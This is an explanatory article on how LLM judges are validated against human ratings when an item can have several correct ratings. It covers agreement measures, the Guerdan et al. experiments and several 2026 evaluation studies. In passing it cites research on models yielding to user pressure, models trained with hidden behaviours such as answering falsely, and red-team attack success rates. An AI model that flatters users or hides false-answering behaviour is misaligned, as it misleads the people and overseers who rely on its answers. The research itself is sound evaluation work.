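# Rating indeterminacy and the validation of LLM-as-a-judge systems

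## How LLM judges are checked against people, and why an item can have several correct ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates the outputs of another AI system, called the target system. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives toxic replies. It can collect a few thousand replies, give each one to the judge with written instructions ("Is this reply toxic? Yes or No") and count the answers. A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one or declare a tie. Human raters can do the same job, but they are slow and expensive, while a model can apply the same instructions to any number of outputs.

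The judge's ratings are useful only if they can stand in for human ones, so evaluators test a judge on a smaller set of outputs that people have also rated. This step is judge validation, which some papers call meta-evaluation. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual test can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge, because it assumes that every output has one correct rating. The paper, by six researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

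The paper has three versions with different headline results, and the final version's result is the one to use. The first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (March 2025), covered five judges and one toxicity task. In it, the standard test picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by the paper's own approach, which compares all the ratings of an item that people and judges consider reasonable. The August 2025 version covered eight judges and 11 tasks and reported a gap of 30%. The final version, from October 2025, covered nine judges and 11 tasks and reported a gap of up to 31%.

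### From several human ratings to one gold label

A standard validation starts with a set of outputs from the target system. An item consists of one output, the question, and the answer options. Several people rate each item, and each must choose exactly one option, which researchers call forced choice. The evaluators then reduce the ratings to a single gold label per item, usually by majority vote. If three of five raters answer No, the gold label is No, and the two Yes answers are discarded. The judge rates the same items, and evaluators treat high agreement with the gold labels as evidence that it can replace the raters.

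*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) follows this procedure, checking its judges against labels aggregated from five experts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI systems, compares its judge with each person separately instead of taking a vote. Six people labeled 90 model responses, with two people labeling each response. This method keeps the minority answers in the data, but when the two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the judge must disagree with one of them.

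The simplest measure of agreement is the hit rate: the number of items on which the judge's rating equals the gold label, divided by the number of items. A lopsided corpus makes it easy to score well. If 90% of replies are harmless, a judge that answers No every time has a hit rate of 0.9. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed share of agreement and C is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each option. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The judge that always answers No has A = 0.9 and C = 0.9, so its kappa is 0. The *EUDAIMONIA* judge agreed with people in 86.7% of comparisons and had a kappa of 0.71, which implies a chance agreement of about 54%.

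Weighted kappa measures agreement on graded scales and gives partial credit for near misses, so it can be high even when the judge and experts often choose different levels. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, one judge matched the experts' label on a five-level score in only 66.7% of examples. Its weighted kappa was 0.84 because the judge and experts were more than one level apart on just two of 135 examples.

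Hit rate and kappa, as evaluators usually apply them here, start from one label per item. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the whole spread of answers. Write h(k) for the share of human raters who chose option k, and j(k) for the share of the judge's answers that fell on option k when evaluators put the same item to it many times. Then, summing over the options,

KL(human ‖ judge) = Σ h(k) · ln( h(k) / j(k) )

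The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It grows as the judge gives too little weight to options that people chose, and it is infinite if the judge never picks an option that some people picked. Swapping h and j generally gives a different number.

These measures can rank two judges in opposite orders. Take a single item with three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Matches the majority? | KL from the human ratings |
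|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Judge Z | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Judge W | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No | 0.09 |

Judge Z wins on hit rate. Judge W wins on KL divergence, where lower is better. (The August 2025 appendix by Guerdan and colleagues makes the same point with a judge W at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and counts it as missing the majority. In fact that judge's most frequent answer is also option 1, so it matches. The figures in the table repair the example.)

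Which of the two judges is better depends on whether option 2 is also correct. If option 1 is the only correct rating and the other 40% of raters made a mistake, judge Z is better, because it gives the correct rating more often than people did. If option 2 is also correct, judge Z gives it only a third of the weight that people gave it, and the majority vote has discarded a correct rating. No formula can settle which case applies, because it depends on the item.

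### Two correct answers to one question

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one rating of an item is correct, depending on how the rater reads the instructions. In one of their examples, raters judge whether a reply that calls something a "rookie mistake" is toxic. A rater can reasonably answer Yes if they take the phrase as a put-down or No if they take it as light teasing, and the question alone gives no reason to prefer either reading.

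Some items have several correct ratings because they are ambiguous, meaning that they lack context a rater would need. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), asks whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may know the word as an affectionate name for fans of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War. Telling the raters who is speaking to whom may well resolve the ambiguity. Vagueness is a fault in the criterion. The instructions ask about "toxic" or "derogatory" language without showing where to draw the line, and more context about William would not fix that.

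Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, frame the distinction slightly differently, in terms of what words mean. They call "harmful" ambiguous because harm may be physical, emotional or reputational, and "tall" vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. Many rating criteria are both ambiguous and vague. An evaluator who settles on emotional harm may still face replies that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. They worry that an LLM judge picks one meaning where several are legitimate and then applies it to everything it rates.

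The 2024 workshop paper rejects dropping such items from the corpus as a general solution, because many people regard safety and harm ratings as inherently subjective and evaluators still need to test models on them. Tighter instructions help, but the more precise ratings may measure the wrong thing. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a rule under which a comment is derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed dictionary. Every item then has exactly one correct rating, but the evaluation is still misleading if the dictionary is poor.

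### Disagreement, open questions and slips

Suppose ten people rate whether the "rookie mistake" reply is toxic, and four answer Yes and six No. The same tally could arise in different ways. The raters may disagree, with four convinced that the reply is toxic and six convinced that it is not, each seeing only one right answer. All ten may find either answer defensible and pick one because the form requires it. Or a few may have misread the reply or clicked the wrong box.

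In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) distinguishes errors, which have causes such as lapses of attention, from "human label variation," which covers every plausible difference between labels. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labeling as a measurement with several sources of variation, including item difficulty, annotator bias and situational noise. Their statistical framework covers both tasks with one shared truth and tasks where the truth differs from person to person, and it includes a diagnostic for telling which description fits a given task better.

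If an evaluator has only forced-choice ratings, it is hard to tell careless raters from careful ones, even by asking each person the same question twice. A careless error seldom repeats, so a changed answer may be a slip. But a rater who finds both Yes and No acceptable may also change answers while paying full attention both times.

### Human disagreement as information

Plank objects to treating variation in labels as noise. She cites work on textual inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data, and she urges dataset makers to release every annotator's labels instead of just the majority vote. She also points out that most researchers who had developed ways to train models on the full spread of labels still evaluated those models against gold labels.

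Evaluators usually measure the probability that a model's answer equals the gold label. In a 2024 workshop paper, Guerdan and colleagues propose instead measuring the probability that the answer is valid, meaning correct under at least one reasonable reading of the instructions. As long as the gold label is itself valid, the second probability can't be lower than the first, so gold labels understate performance on indeterminate tasks. In a simulation, the gap widened as the share of indeterminate items rose. The paper also shows how to bound true performance when evaluators know only roughly how many items are indeterminate, and how to narrow the bounds when they know which ones. All of this rested on randomly generated data and concerned the score of a single model. Choosing between judges is harder because bad gold labels can change their ranking.

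Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, had already used real ratings to study LLM judges. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people decided whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Over the whole set, the judge, a Claude 3 Sonnet model, looked as good as a person. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the judge's majority answer and the human majority. Elangovan and colleagues then grouped the items by how much the people had agreed. On the 58% of items with unanimous labels, alpha was 1.00 among the people and 0.83 for the judge. On the 16% with the least agreement, it was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 for the judge.

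Part of that contrast is built in, because items selected for unanimity have a human score of 1.00 by definition. But the judge also missed 11% of the labels on which all five people agreed, which was not visible in the overall figure. A simpler demonstration in the same paper uses a random labeler. When two people give different labels to an item, a third label drawn at random agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other, so a corpus with many such items makes any judge look better than it is.

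Elangovan and colleagues concluded that evaluators should report results separately for items with high and low human agreement. Where ratings depend on perception, they also proposed comparing the distributions of human and judge ratings. They group items by majority or median human rating, pool the human answers and the judge's answers separately within each group, and measure the distance between the two pools with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is always finite. They acknowledge that pooling can hide a large mismatch on a few items.

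Researchers still commonly compare a judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how models respond when users dispute their answers, reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and human on one coding question and 0.54 between two human coders. Its authors infer that much of the difficulty comes from the coding distinction rather than the judge. They may well be right, but the two kappas would also be close if the judge made its own consistent mistakes on the clear cases. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) sorts its results by how many annotators agreed. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The judge's yes-or-no ratings scored 0.80 against the winning label where three or four people had agreed, and 0.755 where only two had. The authors treat human disagreement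 as a measure of an item's difficulty, but this would misread an indeterminate item, which may be easy and have two right answers.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025) accept that agreement with a single label is unreliable, and argue that distributions can also mislead when they consist of forced choices. In the earlier example, ten raters split four to six between Yes and No, but all of them might find both answers reasonable. A judge whose forced choices split the same way has a KL divergence of zero from them. If allowed to select every reasonable answer, however, the same judge might select only Yes four times in ten and only No the other six. All ten people would accept a rating of Yes, while the judge would select it less than half the time, and the forced choices would not show this difference.

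## What the experiments found, and how far they can be trusted

To measure how often forced-choice ratings lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge, Guerdan and colleagues ran commercial language models as judges on datasets that people had already rated. In the August 2025 version, eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small, rated about 200 items from each of 11 tasks. One task is about whether an online comment is toxic. Three are about inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Four are about the relevance, coherence, fluency or factual consistency of a news article's summary. The last three are about whether an article supports a given sentence, whether a chatbot's reply is understandable, and whether the reply uses a particular fact. The inference tasks had 100 human ratings per item, the summary tasks had eight, and the last three tasks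 had three.

Each judge rated every item 10 times as a forced choice, selecting one option, and 10 times as a response set, with instructions to select all the options that could reasonably apply. Each entry in the judge's multi-label vector is the share of the response sets that include a given option. If nine of the 10 sets include Yes and four include No, the vector is (0.9, 0.4). The entries can add up to more than 1 because a response set can include both options.

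### Two tests of a chosen judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested the judges on two tasks, filtering content and estimating how common a property is. Both require a yes-or-no decision about each item. An item counts as positive (for example, toxic or fluent) if the positive option's entry in the multi-label vector reaches a threshold, τ. With τ = 0.5, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of the raters find "toxic" a reasonable answer.

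Decision consistency is the share of items on which the judge's ratings and the human ratings lead to the same decision, such as whether a content filter allows or suppresses an output. Prevalence bias is the share of items that are positive by the judge's ratings minus the share that are positive by the human ratings. If 30% of replies are toxic by the judge's ratings and 20% by the human ratings, the bias is 0.1. A judge can get many items wrong and still have zero bias if it makes as many false positives as false negatives.

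For each agreement measure, the researchers then found the judge that scored best and checked how it did on the two tests. The loss on each test is the gap between that judge's result and the best result from any judge.

### How the judges and the measures did

Judges differed widely in how they chose when they found two answers reasonable. The sensitivity parameter β measures this as the probability that a rater who chose the negative option also found the positive one reasonable. In the August version, β for summary fluency ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. This means that when a judge answered "not fluent", it would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time at the low end of the range and about half the time at the high end.

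The datasets contain no response sets from people, so the researchers could not measure β for humans. Instead, they assumed a range of values, guided by those they had measured in judges. Averaged over tasks and thresholds, the paper's own measure, the mean squared error between the human and judge multi-label vectors, led to the best choices of judge at every value of β. KL divergence from human to judge did almost as well until human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3, and then fell behind. Hit rate, kappa and the other measures that start from a gold label led to poor choices even when the assumed human β was small.

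The results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On SNLI, one of the inference datasets, the judge with the highest kappa also had the lowest prevalence bias when human β was zero, so the standard method would have picked the least biased judge. On summary fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best by KL divergence from judge to human, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest bias. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the bias, enough to turn a true rate of 60% fluent summaries into a reported 88% or 32%, depending on the direction of the error.

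In the August version's main example, toxicity, Mistral Small ranked first of the eight judges by response sets but seventh by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral Small's were. The notes that Guerdan and colleagues publish with their code describe a similar reversal, in which OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge but ranks fourth by forced choice. The notes do not name the task, but the example probably comes from the final version, because o3-mini was not among the judges in the August version.

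In the abstract of the final version, Guerdan and colleagues do not specify whether the loss of up to 31% is in percent or percentage points. Suppose the better judge makes the same decision as people on 80% of items. A loss of 31 percentage points would put the other judge at 49%, while a loss of 31 percent would put it at about 55%. In the August text, they describe the 0.28 increase in bias as 28%, which suggests percentage points. Either way, 31% is the largest loss they found, and the typical loss is smaller.

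### A simulation with 50 judges

The August version also includes a simulation, in which the researchers knew the right answer because they set the human response sets themselves. They generated 100 items with random human response sets and made 50 judges by distorting the human ratings to different degrees. They then varied whether simulated people and judges who found several options reasonable leaned toward the positive option, leaned away from it or picked at random.

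All the agreement measures did about equally well at finding a good judge when people and judges leaned the same way, but those based on gold labels often led to a bad one when the two leaned in opposite directions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people and judge A both find "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for every item, but people always choose "not toxic" and judge A always chooses "toxic". Judge A then has a hit rate of zero even though its response sets match the human ones perfectly, while judge B, which never finds "toxic" reasonable, has a perfect hit rate.

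Gold labels also failed to separate good judges from mediocre ones. In one setting, four judges tied for the best score on a gold-label measure, so an evaluator could easily have picked one that did badly on the test. This problem disappeared when the simulated task was fully specified, meaning that it had exactly one option for every possible response set. One rating per item on that task worked as well as three ratings per item on a task that was not fully specified.

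Guerdan and colleagues also added mistakes to the simulated human ratings, and the ranking of judges by mean squared error barely changed. They acknowledge in the August appendix that the ranking held up because the simulated judges differed from people in random ways unrelated to the human mistakes. The conclusion in their code notes, that even quick, noisy response sets are good enough for choosing a judge, is therefore too strong. The ranking can flip when human mistakes happen to favor one judge over another. Hurried raters might, for instance, tick the first option that seems reasonable and stop, which would favor judges that also tick few options. In the simulations, mistakes that leaned toward one option also had a large effect on the human estimates of prevalence.

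### The human response sets were assumed

The largest weakness of the experiments on real data is that the human "truth" in both tests is partly made up. Guerdan and colleagues started with the forced choices in each dataset and used an assumed β to convert them into multi-label vectors. If a share p of raters chose Yes, the entry for Yes becomes

p + β(1 − p)

because everyone who chose Yes finds it reasonable, and so does a fraction β of those who chose No. The item is positive if this entry is at least τ. Solving for p gives the share of raters who must have chosen Yes:

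p ≥ (τ − β) / (1 − β)

For a yes-or-no task, then, the whole conversion amounts to counting the same forced choices with a lower cutoff. With τ = 0.5, the cutoff changes as follows:

| Assumed human β | Share who must choose Yes | Out of 8 raters | Out of 3 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

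Once β reaches τ, every item counts as positive, including those for which every rater chose No. The best judge on either test is then one that rates Yes as reasonable for every item. The judges' own β values on fluency went up to 0.53, so a human β from the same range can reach τ.

The researchers also kept β constant within each task, so the converted ratings contain no information about which items have two correct answers. Setting β = 0.3 means assuming that 30% of the people who rejected "toxic" for a plainly harmless comment found it reasonable, the same share as for the "rookie mistake" reply. This fits poorly with rating indeterminacy, which affects some items and not others. Guerdan and colleagues list the uniformity of their rating model as a limitation. A direct test would be to have the same people rate the same items in both formats and measure how much β varies between items.

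The appendix tables that set out the conversion turn a fraction β of the No choices into response sets that contain only Yes, when those sets should contain both Yes and No. This may be a misprint. If the experiments used the conversion as printed, the error would not affect the two tests, which depend only on the positive option, but it would change the mean squared error, which uses the whole vector.

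### How much of the loss would occur in practice

The mean squared error had a built-in advantage, because it compares the same vectors that the two tests use. In its main form it also used the exact β that had produced the human vectors. It did almost as well in a more realistic form, with β estimated from a small sample of paired ratings (100 pairs in the August main text, 200 in its appendix). But those pairs came from the same assumed model, with the same constant β, so β was easier to estimate than it would be with real people. The comparison still indicates how much the other measures lose if the assumptions hold.

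Both tests also use the judge's response sets, even when the evaluator chose the judge by its forced choices. This matters most in the fluency example, where the researchers set human β to zero, so the conversion left the original human forced choices unchanged. The extra bias of 0.28 arose because they picked a judge by its forced choices and then tested its response sets. An evaluator who kept using the judge with forced choices might not see that extra bias.

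For toxicity, Guerdan and colleagues chose contested comments, with an "observed agreement level" between 0.2 and 0.5. If this level is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, nearly all the comments fall below the cutoff when β is zero, and many are above it when β is 0.3. This sample is good for exposing the problem, but in an ordinary corpus, where most comments are clearly harmless, the same change in β would affect fewer decisions and the loss would probably be smaller.

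Chance may explain some of the smaller reversals, but it cannot explain gaps of 28 or 30 points. With 200 items, a decision consistency of about 80% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so two closely matched judges could easily swap ranks.

The judges' β values are firmer evidence because the judges actually answered in both formats. But the researchers did not systematically vary the wording of the prompts or the order of the options, and either might change a judge's β. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so an evaluator choosing a judge today would need to measure β again rather than rely on these rankings.

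### Which measure to use with forced choices alone

Evaluators who have only forced-choice ratings need to pick a measure, and Guerdan and colleagues give conflicting advice. In the main text of the August version, they recommend KL divergence from human to judge and warn against the reverse direction, but a caption in the appendix reports that judge to human performs robustly and human to judge performs poorly. In the code notes, they recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, the symmetric measure that Elangovan and colleagues had used.

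The caption is probably wrong, since the main text repeats its recommendation in the conclusion and cites the simulation in support. The recommendation also has a plausible rationale. Suppose 10% of people choose Yes, while one judge chooses it 1% of the time and another 19% of the time. Both judges are off by nine points, but KL divergence from human to judge is 0.14 for the first and 0.03 for the second, so it penalizes choosing Yes too rarely much more than choosing it too often. In the reverse direction, the figures are 0.07 and 0.04. If some of the people who chose No also found Yes reasonable, support for Yes is higher than 10%, and the heavier penalty is appropriate.

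Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so it doesn't require choosing a direction. But the response sets can't be recovered from any of these measures, so the choice among them matters less as human β grows.

### Evidence from 2026

Two studies from 2026 support the broader point that high agreement can hide failures at the job a judge is meant to do, though neither tests response sets. Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* studies judges that pick the best of several answers to a prompt. On 5,000 prompts with four answers each, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, yet its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which do not help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. In a separate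 check with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised that share from 21% to 61%.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examined whether language models could replace the native speakers who usually check the labels in grammar benchmarks. These benchmarks are made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be acceptable and the other is not. The study tested newer models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna.

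On 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, the models' forced choices matched the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly better than a panel of five people. But on 19 pairs, half or more of the people had rejected the intended label. A check should catch these pairs, and the models caught only 9% to 20% of them, while a single person caught 47%. The models' overall agreement was high because they nearly always sided with the intended label, which is usually right. The gap between the models and a single person was smaller on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where the models caught 38% to 46% of such pairs and a single person caught half.

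Tang and Qu also had the models rate each sentence separately on a scale from 1 to 5. On the English pairs, the models then caught more of the rejected labels, between 38% and 52%, but they also flagged many more pairs that people accepted. Changing the format changed which mistakes the models made, as Guerdan and colleagues would expect, but did not make the models reliable. The estimates are rough because there were only 19 rejected labels in English. The preregistered comparison between the best model and a panel of three people was inconclusive.

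The mistakes also affected the benchmark's results. Among pairs whose labels people supported, 10 smaller language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those flagged by Gemini's ratings than on those accepted. Removing every flagged pair raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the mistakes mainly distorted their absolute scores.

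## What this means for automated evaluation of model behavior

When a developer reports that a model gave harmful answers to 20% of attack prompts, the figure often comes from an LLM judge. Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behavior, call this percentage the attack success rate. Researchers measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and cheating on tasks in much the same way. All these rates depend on how human raters and LLM judges treat outputs that could reasonably be rated either way.

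### One set of outputs, several rates

Suppose a red team collects 1,000 outputs from a chatbot and asks many people whether each one is harmful, Yes or No. The outputs fall into three groups:

| Outputs | Share of raters who choose "harmful" | Share who find "harmful" reasonable, if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.35 | 0.545 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.335 |

By majority vote, only the first group counts as harmful, so the rate is 20%. The last column assumes that 30% of the people who chose "not harmful" also found "harmful" reasonable. With a threshold of τ = 0.5, the middle group also counts as harmful, and the rate is 50%. A judge that matches the majority label on every output has a perfect hit rate and a kappa of 1, but it understates the 50% rate by 30 percentage points.

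The β of 0.3 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The rate stays at 20% until β reaches about 0.23 and then jumps to 50%. It jumps because 300 outputs in the example have identical ratings. In a real corpus the rate would climb more gradually.

The first rate is the share of outputs that most people call harmful when they have to choose, and the second is the share for which at least half of them would accept that label. If 30% of the people who chose "harmful" also found "not harmful" reasonable, then 80% of the outputs would count as harmless by the same rule, and the 300 contested outputs would count as both harmful and harmless. Reporting 20% harmful, 30% contested and 50% harmless would be more informative.

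When outputs are contested, the choice of method can also change which model looks safer. A second chatbot might produce 250 outputs that 80% of raters call harmful and 750 that 5% call harmful. Its rate of harmful outputs is 25% by either method. The first chatbot looks slightly safer by majority vote, at 20%, but by the other method its rate is twice the second's.

### What the validation studies of 2026 could detect

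The four studies below checked LLM judges against human labels. Each rater gave one answer per question, so none of the studies could measure indeterminacy directly, though some could detect more of it indirectly than others.

Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, measured how often models give up a position when a user challenges it with philosophical arguments, such as the claim that a model has no lasting self and so no binding commitments. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the model's original one and scored it as holding firm, yielding partly or yielding fully. The main rate, which counts both kinds of yielding, ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super 120B to 86.7% for Ministral 8B.

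On 152 items, the judge and the human labels agreed 77.6% of the time about whether the model had yielded, with a kappa of 0.51. Two people labeled 30 of those items. Their kappa with each other was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. Most disagreements were about partial yielding, and the judge and the human labels were at opposite extremes on only 2.6% of items. Au and Noronha conclude that the main source of error is ambiguity near the boundary, not a systematic fault in the judge. This is plausible, but with 30 items each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.17, and forced-choice labels can't distinguish ambiguity from mistakes.

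The results depend heavily on whether partial yielding counts. Nemotron had the lowest overall yielding rate of the eight model configurations, but its rate of full yielding was the second highest, at 10.0% compared with Ministral's 12.2%. The gap between the two models is 63 points if partial yielding counts and two points if it doesn't. A "partial" grade is supposed to mean that the model gave some ground, but the scale had no option for raters who found both "held firm" and "yielded" reasonable. Those raters may choose "partial" too, and nobody can tell afterward which they meant.

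A validation study with a single annotator can't even measure disagreement between people. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts many times on two small models to find failures that five tries per prompt had missed. To check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, one author scored 200 responses without seeing its labels. The annotator and the judge agreed on 80.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.598. The annotator reported high confidence on 199 of the 200, so the confidence scale does little to identify ambiguous cases, as the paper acknowledges. Confidence ratings would be a poor test of indeterminacy anyway, because a person can be sure that a response is a failure and still accept that a colleague could reasonably pass it.

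Borderline responses matter more than usual in this study because a prompt counts as failing if the judge flags any one of 150 responses. If a prompt produces only borderline responses and the judge flags 1% of them, the chance of at least one flag is 78%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of failing prompts rose from 771 with five responses each to 1,554 with 150. Many of the added prompts may well produce rare but real failures, but the validation cannot show how many produce only borderline responses.

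Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) used a more factual criterion in *Refusing the Impossible*. They asked 17 models for code that no one could write as requested, for example because it needed a package that does not exist or an algorithm that contradicts a theorem. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, received a note explaining why each request was impossible. It labeled 54% of the responses as containing something invented. The researchers labeled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every response where they disagreed with the judge. After that step, agreement was 94% and kappa was 0.91.

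Re-examining labels is a good way to catch slips, but the researchers re-examined only the disagreements, so the process could raise the agreement and never lower it. It also left a single label on any response where two were justified. The high kappa may still be about right, because whether a package exists is a matter of fact. The judge and the researchers agreed on only 67% of 42 responses when the question was more interpretive and they had to decide whether the model had fabricated confidently, hedged or quietly solved a different task.

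*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) has the most thorough check of the four. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained models to describe their own hidden behaviors, such as answering questions falsely, and used LLM judges to decide whether the descriptions were accurate. Six raters (the first author, three volunteers and two language models) then labeled samples of the descriptions without seeing the judges' verdicts. The first author and the two AI raters agreed with one another more (kappa 0.64 to 0.66) than any of them agreed with the judge (0.41 to 0.61) on whether a description matched the true behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński infer that the judge's errors were systematic, which a comparison with one annotator could not have shown.

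They also recomputed their rates from the raters' votes, weighting every vote equally instead of taking the majority vote for each response. Some rates changed a lot. A judge had counted 420 of one model's 500 self-reports as accurate descriptions of a general tendency, but the raters' votes imply roughly 110 to 150. For the 1,000 chatbot outputs above, equal weighting would give a harmful rate of 29%. Averaging this way keeps the minority votes and needs no threshold, but it still relies on forced choices.

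When raters in this study judged whether a self-report was broad or narrow, they could also answer that it did not report the behavior at all, and they did so in 23% of judgments. That option helps when neither "broad" nor "narrow" is right, but a rater who finds both reasonable must still pick one.

### Judges that read the same rules differently

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.42.

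The researchers found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the spec rather than oversight. In one case, the judges differed on whether a response that deliberately omits relevant information is still factual. In another, o3 flagged an educational answer about loan underwriting algorithms for having no explicit financial disclaimer.

A developer who relied on Claude alone would therefore report a violation rate about 12 points higher than one who relied on either of the others. If the spec supports both readings, a gold label would only hide the choice between them, and the spec's writers need to decide which one they meant. Checking where judges disagree is an easy way to find ambiguous passages, but it won't find all of them, because the judges may all miss a reading that people consider reasonable.

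### Tightening the criterion and adding a Maybe

An evaluator should start with the wording of the task. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters, whenever possible, how to resolve cases with several right answers. Dasu and colleagues did this with six decision rules. Under one of them, a response that calls the task impossible and then writes the code anyway counts as a hallucination. Such responses made up about 19% of all hallucinations, so the opposite rule would have lowered the 54% hallucination rate by about 10 percentage points. Either rule is defensible, but the paper states which one it used, so readers know what the rate includes.

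Better wording may make multi-label ratings unnecessary for factual criteria, but the evidence is less encouraging for broader ones. Broadwater and Broadwater's annotator trained on the benchmark's rubric between two rounds of validation, yet agreement with the judge, on comparable definitions, rose only from 74.1% to 79.0%. OpenAI's spec is detailed, but three capable models still interpreted it differently. In the notes to their code, Guerdan and colleagues agree that better definitions reduce indeterminacy, and they offer their method for what remains.

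For a Yes-or-No question, the next step is to add a Maybe option and tell raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. The task is then fully specified, because Yes, No and Maybe cover every possible response set. Defining Maybe this clearly is essential, because in the toxicity data that Guerdan and colleagues used, one option covered both "No" and "Unsure", which grouped raters who saw nothing toxic with raters who could not decide.

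This solution works poorly for longer scales. Three options have seven possible response sets, but a five-point scale has 31, which is too many to offer as separate answers. For the August experiments, Guerdan and colleagues reduced the five-point summary ratings to two options, counting 4 and 5 as positive, because eight ratings per item were too few to estimate how often people would choose each of the 31 sets.

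Continuous scores and open-ended feedback fall outside the method altogether. An evaluator can turn a score into a yes-or-no label, but some of the ambiguity is then out of reach. The benchmark StrongREJECT, which Broadwater and Broadwater also used, scores a response as

S = (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s are ratings of how convincing and how specific the response is. Broadwater and Broadwater counted any score above 0 as a failure and kept 0.5 as a stricter cutoff. Response sets for the final label could show that a case is contested, but not whether the doubt is about the refusal, the convincingness or the specificity.

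### Collecting response sets

Where adding a defined "Maybe" option is impractical, evaluators can collect response sets, in which people and LLM judges select every label they consider reasonable. They can then choose the judge whose multi-label vectors are closest to the human ones and keep collecting its ratings in the same format.

Asking the judge for response sets takes no more calls than forced choice, or twice as many if the evaluator wants both formats. The effect on human effort is less certain. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that response sets may be easier for simple questions, because raters don't have to agonize over choosing one answer, but slower for long lists, because raters must consider each option separately. They call for more research on both points.

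The larger expense is collecting enough ratings per item. According to the August appendix, one to three ratings per item are generally too few to choose a good judge, whichever agreement measure the evaluator uses. A fully specified task needs fewer ratings, which is another reason to try adding a Maybe option first. Most of the behavior studies above had only one or two human labels per item, so adopting response sets would mean paying for more ratings or validating on fewer items.

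Raters might also tick every option. If they all did so for every output, each entry in the vectors would be 1, and no threshold could separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. In their code notes, Guerdan and colleagues reply that forcing a single choice only hides the uncertainty. That answers the objection well for items that really have two correct ratings, but not for raters who tick both boxes to save effort. Evaluators can catch these raters by mixing in outputs with one obvious answer. Recording each rater's forced choice as well would at least show which way they lean.

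### Correcting old forced-choice ratings

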